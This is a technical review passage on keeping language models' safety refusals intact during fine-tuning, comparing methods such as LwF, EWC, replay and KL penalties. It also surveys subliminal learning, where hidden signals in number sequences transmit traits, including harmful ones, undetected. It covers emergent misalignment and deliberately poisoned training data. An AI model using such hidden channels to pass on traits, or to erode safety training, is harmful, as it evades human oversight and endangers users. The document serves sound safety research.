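With more layers, recovery also depends on the current weights. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, so its output is a × b × x, and the product ab is 1 in the reference copy. Distillation closes the gap at a rate proportional to a² + b². If forgetting has reduced both weights from 1 to 0.1, that rate is a hundred times lower, and if both reach exactly zero, the gradient is zero too. A weakened memory therefore recovers slowly at first, which weakly resembles how noise favours strong patterns in an attractor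 network.

Chen and colleagues tested essentially the same formula in large language models. They gave the teacher a trait, such as a preference for cats, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student was the same model without the vector, and it had to learn its own vector from the teacher's responses on a task of generating number sequences. In their formula, the variance becomes the Fisher information for those sequences, the same measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses.

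With 500 sequences and 10,000 steps, recovery was 0.99 in the directions that affected the output most and 0.77 in those that affected it least. The student's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the vector the formula predicted, where 1 means the same direction. These results are good support for the linear calculation when the change is small, but a steering vector is much simpler than the changes that fine-tuning makes to a whole model.

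For small changes to the weights, a KL penalty on probe inputs therefore works much like EWC, except that the probe inputs determine how strongly each direction of change is penalized. A company without the old data can still use this penalty, but it will strongly resist only changes that affect the model's outputs on the probe inputs.

### Using the new data as probe inputs

The most convenient probe inputs are the new training data, because the developer already has them. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced this method, usually called LwF, for image classifiers.

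The developer first runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities it gives to the old categories. A photograph of a bird might get 0.9 for one old category, 0.09 for another and 0.01 for a third. The developer then adds outputs for the new categories and trains only these at first, before training the whole network to minimise

total loss = new-task loss + λ × average of (−Σ y′ log ŷ′) + weight decay

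The sum is over the old categories. Both the recorded probabilities y′ and the network's current ones ŷ′ are softened by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Li and Hoiem set T to 2, which turns 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives the less likely categories more weight, so the network also has to preserve the resemblances that the old network found. They usually set λ to 1. Other measures of similarity worked nearly as well, so the exact form of the penalty seems to matter little.

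Their main tests started with a network that could classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. The table shows its percentage accuracy on those categories before and after it learned something new.

| New task | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After LwF | After training on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, similar to ImageNet | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
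| Bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

LwF prevented more than half of the forgetting when the new images were photographs, but only about 28 per cent when they were digits. This fits the linear calculation, because images of digits vary in few of the ways that matter for recognising photographs. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) also predicts that LwF will help when the old and new tasks are similar.

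The comparison may understate the benefit, because the fine-tuned networks also trained their new outputs first. Without that step, fine-tuning on birds reduced accuracy on the old task to 42.5 per cent, while LwF kept it at 53.5 per cent.

Li and Hoiem also tried pulling all the shared weights back towards their old values with equal strength. LwF did better, and they suggest that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. This supports comparing outputs, but it does not show that LwF would beat EWC, which pulls some weights back more strongly than others.

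Another group, which independently developed a nearly identical method called A-LTM, found much more forgetting than Li and Hoiem did and concluded that old data were necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks. They began with a well-trained network and added smaller tasks, while the other group moved from small old datasets to large new ones. A company adapting a large language model is usually in Li and Hoiem's position, but its new data may still be a poor sample of the old behaviour.

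*In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) points out that LwF can cover any number of tasks by adding a distillation term for each earlier set of outputs. But when Li and Hoiem added several tasks in turn, they recorded new responses from the latest network each time, so the targets could reflect earlier forgetting. In these experiments, LwF did worse on the older tasks than training on all the data.

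For the company with the legal documents, LwF would mean comparing the current model's next-word probabilities on those documents with the reference copy's. The documents contain few dangerous requests, if any, so only safety tests can show whether this protects refusals.

### Subliminal learning

In LwF, the network still has to produce outputs for the old task. A student can also learn a behaviour from teacher outputs that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this phenomenon, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

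In their main experiment, they prompted a language model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. They kept only responses in a strict format, so the data contained nothing but numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on these sequences. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal was, it chose owls far more often than before.

The same method worked with other animals and trees, and with computer code or mathematical reasoning in place of the numbers. It could also transmit broadly harmful behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither a language model judge nor the researchers, reading the data themselves, could reliably detect the traits in it.

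Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the number experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a preference for cats as the trait. The original model named cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers, which rose to 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named cats in 2.9 per cent, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

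Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the mechanism is easier to follow. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. All the outputs are computed from the same inner layers. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs, but this training also changes the inner layers and therefore the extra outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

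The student's training includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, yet in Li and colleagues' version it classified 75.16 per cent of real digits correctly. A student with different initial weights got 9.52 per cent right, about what guessing would give. The effect depended on changes to the shared inner layers. When Li and colleagues let only those layers change, the student still reached 73.11 per cent. When they froze those layers and trained only the extra outputs, it stayed at 8.37 per cent, the same as with no training.

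Cloud and colleagues help explain this by proving that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. More precisely, as Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues restate it in *Learning Through Noise* (2026), the student's update has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's, so the two updates point at most 90 degrees apart.

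For squared error, let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. On a probe input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the Jacobian. One step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step never points against Δ. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's training had no effect on its output for that input, which corresponds to the unvaried direction in the linear calculation.

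If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some task, the student's step also tends to reduce the loss on that task. But the theorem does not give the size of this reduction, and real training takes many steps. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to longer training by splitting each update into a part that always helps and other parts that, they argue, average out. In their digit classifier, the pull towards the right answers was weak and noisy at each step but positive over time. The assumption that the other parts average out is harder to justify for a large language model.

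Cloud and colleagues studied how a student acquires a trait, so applying their theorem to rehearsal is a further inference, but the algebra carries over. A fine-tuned model starts out identical to its reference copy, and new training moves it away. If the distance is small, a small distillation step on any probe input moves the model back towards the reference or leaves the distance unchanged. But new training is pulling the model in other directions at the same time, so the theorem does not guarantee that the old behaviour will survive. It also does not show whether an aligned teacher can restore safety behaviour that a model has already lost.

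### Whether the models must start from the same weights

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences generated by one base model did not reliably transmit traits to a different one. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did transmit traits to each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. The *Nature* version of the paper covers this case by requiring the two base models to be the same or "behaviourally matched".

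Brockers and colleagues argue that the condition is narrower. In their digit classifiers, they gave the student's two hidden layers new random weights but kept its output layers the same as the teacher's at the start. Transfer became less efficient but recovered when the network had enough extra outputs. When they instead randomised the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance however many extra outputs there were. The student may learn the teacher's internal representation, but it can classify digits only if the weights of its digit outputs fit that representation.

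This is consistent with Li and colleagues' 9.52 per cent, since their student with different initial weights presumably had a different output layer too. Sharing all the initial weights is not always enough for transfer. When Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of a teacher and student that started out identical, transfer collapsed beyond a certain width because training noise made the output layers drift apart.

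For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different initial weights or with the same pretraining data in a different order. The table shows the results for students trained on a teacher's numbers. The second column gives the share of students that had a stronger animal preference after training than every control student. The third gives the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

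| What teacher and student had in common | Share above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures, so shared initial weights are not necessary, but they made the effect much larger in Pythia. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. These results may therefore overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

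Tang and colleagues got a different result when they let the student write ordinary text and trained it on the teacher's full next-word probabilities. Students whose teacher came from a different model often picked up the trait as well as those whose teacher came from the same model. But the full probabilities include those for the animal's name, even at points where neither model writes it. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student. Some of the transfer between different models therefore seems to come directly from training on the words for the trait.

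Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, take the opposite view on initial weights. They argue that a trait affects the teacher's numbers through accidental connections unrelated to meaning, and that a student can decode the numbers only if it shares those connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. This made the rise in animal preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

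This is reasonable evidence that accidental connections matter, though noisy weights may also make a model easier to change. The teacher and student always shared initial weights, so it does not show whether sharing them is necessary. The noise also has a different role from Wei and Koulakov's, because it is a fixed change to the weights, made once before training, whereas theirs is a continuing fluctuation in activity.

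The dispute matters less for rehearsal than for subliminal learning in general, because the reference copy is an earlier version of the same model. Its output layers and most of its internal structure should match the current model's unless the new training has been severe.

### How the trait reaches the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that a single steering vector accounts for most of the effect. Prompting a teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and they found that training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. They acknowledge that this leaves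 part of the effect unexplained.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students of a teacher with an added steering vector imitated that vector, but students of a prompted teacher did not, although they acquired the preference just as well. Part of the conflict may come from the measurements, because Blank and colleagues derived their vector from the effect of the prompt itself, and Hadley and Gultepe from how the model responded when asked to talk about each animal. The two groups also used different models. But Hadley and Gultepe report that training a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers failed too, which is harder to explain this way.

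A second disagreement concerns the training method. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when training all the weights. They found transfer only with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, and not with plain gradient descent.

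Tang and colleagues found a counterexample to both restrictions. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the trait transferred when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than an adaptive optimiser, so some of the earlier failures may have come from the training settings. LoRA is therefore not essential, but this result doesn't show that full training transmits traits reliably in larger models.

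Nief and colleagues' other main result is more worrying for rehearsal. They trained a student with Qwen's short default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. At one LoRA rank, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the prompt was present and 12.9 per cent when it was missing, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. Switching off the LoRA correction at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for some animals. If safety behaviour recovered in the same way, it might look intact in tests that used the training prompt but fail in conversations without it.

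### Choosing probe inputs and deciding how many to use

In Li and colleagues' digit classifier, random noise passed on more of the teacher's ability than real images of digits did. Images with shuffled pixels did worse, and images of a single constant value did worse still or failed altogether. As in the linear case, their explanation is that noise varies in more directions and so tests more of what the teacher has learned.

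Probe inputs have to vary in ways that the network can detect, so plain noise is not the best choice for every network. Brockers and colleagues transferred digit recognition to a convolutional student using noise in which neighbouring pixels had related values, because independent noise did not reliably activate the student's filters. This agrees with the earlier failure of pseudorehearsal with white noise in convolutional networks.

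In the language model, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt for the cat-loving teacher. Students trained on its responses to random numbers named cats in 90.8 per cent of answers, compared with 63.1 per cent for random gibberish and 34.3 per cent for medical questions. Li and colleagues interpret this as further evidence for varied inputs. But gibberish transmitted less than numbers despite seeming at least as varied, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. The medical result is the most relevant to a company with specialised documents. Narrow text can transmit some of an unrelated trait, though much less than random numbers can.

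The number of examples needed depends on how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on. Published demonstrations often use tens of thousands of number sequences. Chen and colleagues asked whether small sets lack information about the trait or whether the sampled numbers are too noisy. They trained two students on the same sequences, one using the sampled numbers and the other using the teacher's full probabilities. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the steering vector almost exactly from the full probabilities, while recovery from the sampled numbers remained well below that even with tens of thousands.

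The reason is that training corrects the weakly varied directions last, and random errors in the samples have the most effect there. With 500 sequences, the error reached its lowest point after 100 updates and then rose. With more sequences, it reached its lowest point later. Chen and colleagues also found that drawing new responses to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, so the extra data were mainly averaging out noise. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that, with full probabilities, a few hundred texts produced about 90 per cent of the transfer they got from 20,000.

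This helps rehearsal, because a developer with a reference copy can calculate its full probabilities for any text. But a few hundred texts will be enough only if the old behaviour affects the model's responses to them. Even with more samples to average out noise, the developer cannot detect a direction in which the probe inputs never vary.

### How much of this is implicit rehearsal

LwF rehearses the old image categories explicitly, because the network keeps giving answers in those categories throughout the new training and the loss corrects them. This is close to pseudorehearsal, with new images in place of random ones. The same method could rehearse another behaviour implicitly. If a company applied it to legal documents, it would explicitly rehearse the model's way of continuing legal text, but any benefit to refusals would come through shared weights, since no refusals would appear during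 the training.

The digit classifier is the clearest case of an implicit route. The student trains on extra outputs and noise images, and it gets better at recognising digits even though the training never uses its digit outputs. Training on number sequences is similar when the student sees only the sampled numbers. Training on full next-word probabilities is a mixed case, because these can include the reference copy's probabilities for the words that express the old behaviour.

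None of these methods fully matches Wei and Koulakov's idea, because the teacher holds the old behaviour throughout training. If someone deleted this reference copy halfway through, distillation would have no target and could restore nothing more, unless the developer had already recorded the copy's responses, as in LwF. Wei and Koulakov's network has no such copy, and noise would go on renewing any memory that was still strong enough. If a developer used the digit and number experiments to maintain old behaviour, "implicit rehearsal from a stored copy" would be a more accurate name for them.

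With a reference copy, as with implicit rehearsal, the developer does not need to keep a growing archive or list the behaviours to protect. But distillation preserves any faults the model had when the developer froze it, along with the behaviour worth keeping, and has no way to separate the two.

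## How well safety behaviour survives without the safety data

In theory, a frozen reference copy should help a language model keep refusing dangerous requests while it learns something else, even if the new training data include no refusals. In experiments with harmless new data, one method that uses a reference copy preserved refusals almost as well as replaying safety examples did. But it failed when a fifth of the new data were harmful, and a similar method had almost no effect in other experiments.

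Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, made the broadest comparison. They trained LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 safety examples, starting from a version without safety training. Half of the examples were harmful requests paired with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that looked harmful, which discourage a model from refusing too much.

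They then fine-tuned the model on one of three new tasks: 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at rank 8 and made three passes through the data. Afterwards, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers, and the reported rates are averages over three sets of requests.

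The table sorts the methods by what they need from the earlier training. The new data were harmless, and all figures are percentages.

| Needed from the past | Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: accuracy | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
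| Safety examples | Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Safety examples | A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Safety examples and Fisher information | Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Fisher information and old weights | Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Reference copy | Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
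| Weights before and after safety training | MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

After plain fine-tuning on maths, the model answered two thirds of the harmful requests, although the maths problems had nothing to do with safety. Fine-tuning on film reviews did much less damage, so the amount of damage depends on the new task as well as the method.

The maths test used 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. DER's apparent loss of 2.8 points could therefore be chance, but EWC's fall from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent on code is probably real.

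### Safety examples and statistics computed from them

DER, which replays old inputs together with the model's original scores for them, needed only 250 stored examples for maths and reviews and 500 for code, or 5 per cent of the size of each new dataset. Even fewer may be enough, since when Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the maths data harmful, DER kept attack success at 3.5 per cent with 50 stored examples and 2.3 per cent with 250. A developer that shared even a small sample of safety examples could therefore help a company that adapts its model.

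A-GEM, a version of gradient episodic memory that needs less computation, uses the stored examples only to check and correct updates. It worked nearly as well as DER on harmless data, but its attack success rate rose to 16.6 per cent when a tenth of the maths data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues point out that such methods perform poorly when the old and new objectives conflict. Another probable reason is that A-GEM never trains on the stored refusals, so it cannot repair damage that the correction fails to prevent.

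Refresh learning combines replay with a brief step before each update that partly undoes what the model has learned. It had the lowest attack success of all the methods, but accuracy on film reviews fell by about eight points.

EWC performed poorly, although a developer can calculate its Fisher information in advance, which seems ideal for the company with the legal documents. On maths, it left attack success at 44.8 per cent. On code, it kept attack success down to 8.7 per cent but prevented much of the new learning. The penalty seems to have been too weak for maths and too strong for code.

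Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, also found that EWC gave uneven protection. They took models that already had safety training from their developers and fine-tuned them on four tasks in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. EWC reduced attack success, averaged over the four stages and three runs, from 36.7 to 17.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2 to 40.2 per cent in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 16.6 to 14.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B.

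Those figures show a slight improvement in safety for LLaMA, although Bach and colleagues describe the result as worse. On HarmBench, a broader collection of attacks, EWC did score worse than plain fine-tuning, at 31.0 against 27.8 per cent. Both differences are small compared with the variation in the measurements, so EWC probably had little effect in that model.

MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change from the original base model is larger, the one after safety training or the one after the new task. It needs no examples, but it protected refusals less well than LwF and lost more accuracy on reviews and code.

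### A reference copy and harmless new data

Alssum and colleagues adapted LwF to match the reference copy's last hidden state instead of its output probabilities. The last hidden state is the list of numbers from which a language model calculates its next-token scores. The penalty is the squared difference between the two models' hidden states.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to implicit rehearsal of safety behaviour. The maths problems contained no dangerous requests, so the model did not practise refusing, yet attacks succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time instead of 66.0 per cent.

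Alternatively, the penalty may have limited change across the whole model. Matching every number in the last hidden state is a strict requirement, and LwF had the lowest maths accuracy of any method compared. Its 20.4 per cent isn't clearly worse than DER's 22.0, but the gap was much larger on Mistral-7B, where plain fine-tuning reached 49.8 per cent, DER 48.2 and LwF 36.6. To tell whether LwF selectively protects old behaviour or resists learning in general, an experimenter would need to compare methods at the same accuracy on the new task.

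Bach and colleagues tried a similar idea with a different result. They added a KL penalty towards the original aligned model. Attack success barely changed:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 33.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 17.8% |

The two studies used different models and tasks, and Bach and colleagues' models went through four rounds of training instead of one. Matching hidden states may also preserve more than matching probabilities. Or the KL penalty may have been too weak, since it barely reduced accuracy on the new tasks, if at all, whereas LwF's penalty clearly restricted learning in at least one model. These results don't show which explanation is right, so LwF's success is not yet good evidence that every kind of comparison with a reference copy will protect refusals.

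Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, show how much the strength and timing of such a penalty can matter. They wanted to stop a student model from picking up a teacher's preference for an animal while learning maths from the teacher's worked solutions. Their method, liminal training, penalises the student's KL divergence from its original version. The penalty stays at full strength during the first pass through the data, then gradually falls to zero.

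Across five models, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the favoured animal by 3.3 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by 0.9. Maths accuracy rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. Applying the penalty late worked less well, and changing the strength of a constant penalty traded off learning maths against avoiding the trait.

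The loss in performance varied. In Llama-3-8B, liminal training reduced the gain in maths by about seven points. Preventing a model from acquiring a new preference also differs from preserving its refusals. But both depend on limiting unintended changes during training, so it would be worth testing Bach and colleagues' KL penalty at several strengths and with an early schedule.

### When some of the new data are harmful

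A company may not know whether its data contain harmful examples, and someone may have put them there deliberately. Alssum and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by replacing part of the maths data with harmful requests and answers, keeping the total number of examples the same. The table gives the attack success rates for LLaMA2-7B.

| Share of new data that was harmful | Plain fine-tuning | DER | LwF |
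|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

LwF appeared unaffected when 10 per cent of the data were harmful, but lost most of its benefit at 20 per cent. DER weakened only slightly, even at 30 per cent.

However, the LwF results for harmless data and for data that were 10 per cent harmful are suspiciously similar. In the main comparisons, attack success for both is 2.7 per cent on maths, 2.1 on reviews and 4.3 on code. Accuracy on maths and reviews is also identical, and accuracy on code differs by 0.6 points, or one problem in a test of 164. The figure of 2.8 in the table above comes from a separate comparison of different shares of harmful data.

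Alssum and colleagues do not explain the match. It could be a coincidence, but a copying error is at least plausible, because the two sets of runs used different training data and attack success with A-GEM rose from 0.9 to 16.6 per cent under the same change. If the results for harmless data were mistakenly copied into those for 10 per cent harmful data, LwF may fail at a lower share of harmful data than the table suggests. If the 10 per cent results were copied into the harmless-data results instead, the conclusion about harmless data probably still holds, because removing harmful examples should not make the model less likely to refuse.

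The collapse is plausible, because LwF uses the new data both to train the model and to compare it with the reference copy. On a harmful example, the new-task loss pushes the model to comply, while the comparison pulls it back towards refusing. The refusal survives only if the comparison penalty is strong enough. DER's stored refusals come from a separate buffer, so contaminating the new data does not remove them from training.

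Alssum and colleagues suggest that distillation becomes hard to optimise when the new data differ greatly from what the teacher learned on. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't by itself explain such a sudden change between 10 and 20 per cent. Tests at intermediate shares would show whether the threshold is real.

The results for other models are less favourable to LwF. These runs also used the maths task, probably with the paper's default of 10 per cent harmful data.

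| Model | Method | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 83.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DER | 7.1% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-7B | LwF | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemma-2B | Plain fine-tuning | 78.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2B | DER | 4.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-2B | LwF | 11.1% | 28.2% |

DER was safer and more accurate in both, but LwF prevented most of the loss of refusals, which is encouraging for a method that stores no safety examples.

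DER's main drawback was that it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues trained models on data that were 10 per cent harmful, then tested them on three sets of safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. With DER, LLaMA2-7B refused 14.4 per cent of these safe requests after the maths task, 8.9 per cent after reviews and 16.1 per cent after code. With LwF, it refused 3.0, 1.4 and 2.1 per cent. With plain fine-tuning, it refused only about 1 per cent, but it also answered most of the harmful requests.

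Alssum and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the additional safety data, but the choice of data may matter as much as the amount. They describe the DER buffer as containing only harmful requests and refusals, although half of the original safety training consisted of harmless requests that looked harmful. If so, the model would rehearse refusing but not answering these harmless requests. Including both kinds of example in the buffer might prevent the extra refusals.

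A reference copy refuses some requests and answers others, so training a model to match it need not favour refusals over answers. This would be an advantage of implicit rehearsal, but the over-refusal test used LwF with 10 per cent harmful data, and the results for that condition are in doubt.

### Restoring safety with an aligned teacher

A reference copy might also repair safety behaviour after a model has lost it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this in models they had first made unsafe by fine-tuning each one on bad responses of one narrow type, such as harmful medical advice. The models then also gave harmful answers on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

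To repair the damage, the researchers used the original model as the teacher. It answered 240 harmless prompts on 29 subjects, five times each, and the unsafe student learned to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on these answers. Another language model then judged which of the student's responses were coherent but harmful or untruthful. In tests of medical and financial advice and critique, the share of such responses fell from 75.3 to 0.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 70.1 to 0.6 per cent in Qwen3-14B.

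The form of training mattered little. The model also returned close to its original behaviour when it trained only on the text of the teacher's answers, or when it wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each token. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses also worked, even when those responses differed in subject and type of request from the harmful training.

The teacher could even repair the student using the bad examples that had caused the problem. With 800 of these, harmful responses in Llama fell to 3.3 per cent, because the student learned the teacher's probabilities at each point in the text instead of imitating the text itself. The paper reports 0.4 per cent for Qwen in the same test, but every number in that row matches the one for Llama with harmless prompts, so this may be a copying error.

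These results are strong evidence that a reference copy can restore lost safety behaviour, but weaker evidence for implicit rehearsal, because the 240 prompts included ordinary requests for advice. The teacher's sound answers to these requests were examples of the behaviour the student had lost, so most of the rehearsal was explicit.

Prompts less closely related to the lost behaviour might work less well. Askin and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which an unsafe teacher trained a safe Llama student. With the broad prompts and full next-token probabilities, 71.5 per cent of the student's responses were harmful. With maths problems, the figure was 31.8 per cent, despite more than six times as many training examples. If safe behaviour transfers in the same way, legal documents may transfer less of it than general conversation.

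Askin and colleagues also caution that the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment. Training with an unsafe teacher made a safe student only partly unsafe, whereas training with a safe teacher restored an unsafe student almost completely. The earlier safety training may explain this difference, because much of its effect might remain in the weights and be easy to reactivate. They also mention that the prompts may have been better suited to transferring good behaviour than bad.

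The caveat would matter greatly to someone trying to create safety behaviour from nothing, but it matters less to the company with the legal documents, whose model has already received safety training. A bigger problem is that these students had learned nothing worth keeping from the narrow fine-tuning, so they lost nothing useful by returning to the original model. The company would want to restore refusals without erasing what its model had learned about the documents, which the experiment did not test.

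### Choosing which new examples to use

Bach and colleagues' method requires nothing from the safety training. It calculates each new example's gradient norm, which measures how strongly that example would change the weights, and uses it to select examples that seem less likely to damage the model.

The gradient is usually large when the model gives the target answer a low probability. Training pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 0.1 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and in proportion to 0.99 if the probability is 0.01. Bach and colleagues suggest that in an aligned model, such large corrections may also undo the changes safety training made.

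The method first discards examples in each batch whose loss is unusually high or low. From the rest, it keeps those with gradient norms closest to the median, usually 20 per cent of the batch. In a preliminary test on 3,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1 per cent to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7 per cent after training on random examples, and to 5.8 per cent after training on those near the median.

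The table gives average attack success over the four tasks in turn.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. But choosing examples with gradient sizes near the median helped much more. Average accuracy on the new tasks was then about the same as with plain fine-tuning in LLaMA-3.1 and slightly higher in the two Qwen models. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with those near the median.

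Limiting the size of large updates worked much less well, reducing attack success in Qwen2.5 only to 31.2 per cent. The problem therefore seems to depend on which examples the model learns from, not just on how far each one moves the weights.

Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients often required very short answers, while the aligned models tended to write longer ones. This mismatch in length can't be the only cause of damage, because in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, labelling film reviews required the shortest answers but reduced refusals far less than maths did.

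This method reduces interference without rehearsing anything. It does not strengthen a refusal that has already weakened, and enough rounds of training could still erode it. The results vary widely, particularly in LLaMA-3.1, where the standard deviation was 17.3 points around an average of 18.3. Calculating the gradients increases the computation by about 51 per cent. Still, the company could apply the method to its legal documents without any safety examples or access to the original training process.

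### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to reduce interference is on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The usual form is reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up objects. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better.

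They traced this to how far the model's answers moved on the new task. Many new tasks have several acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning tends to favour those to which the model already gives high probability. Suppose a model shown a handwritten 4 gives probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "6" and 0.2 to "7", and the new task accepts any even digit. The closest correct solution drops "7" and scales up the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives a KL divergence of 0.22 from the old probabilities. If the supplied labels always say "6", the divergence rises to 1.20.

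In a small network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it explained 71 per cent. Changes in the weights explained only 58 per cent in the small network, even when scaled by the Fisher information, as in EWC. This may help explain EWC's uneven results.

Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed correct labels that kept the divergence from the original model as small as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from choosing a solution close to the original model, and on-policy training is one way to find one.

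This is reduced interference rather than rehearsal, because the model never practises its earlier tasks. The reward concerns only the new task, so nothing in the training restores a behaviour the model has started to lose.

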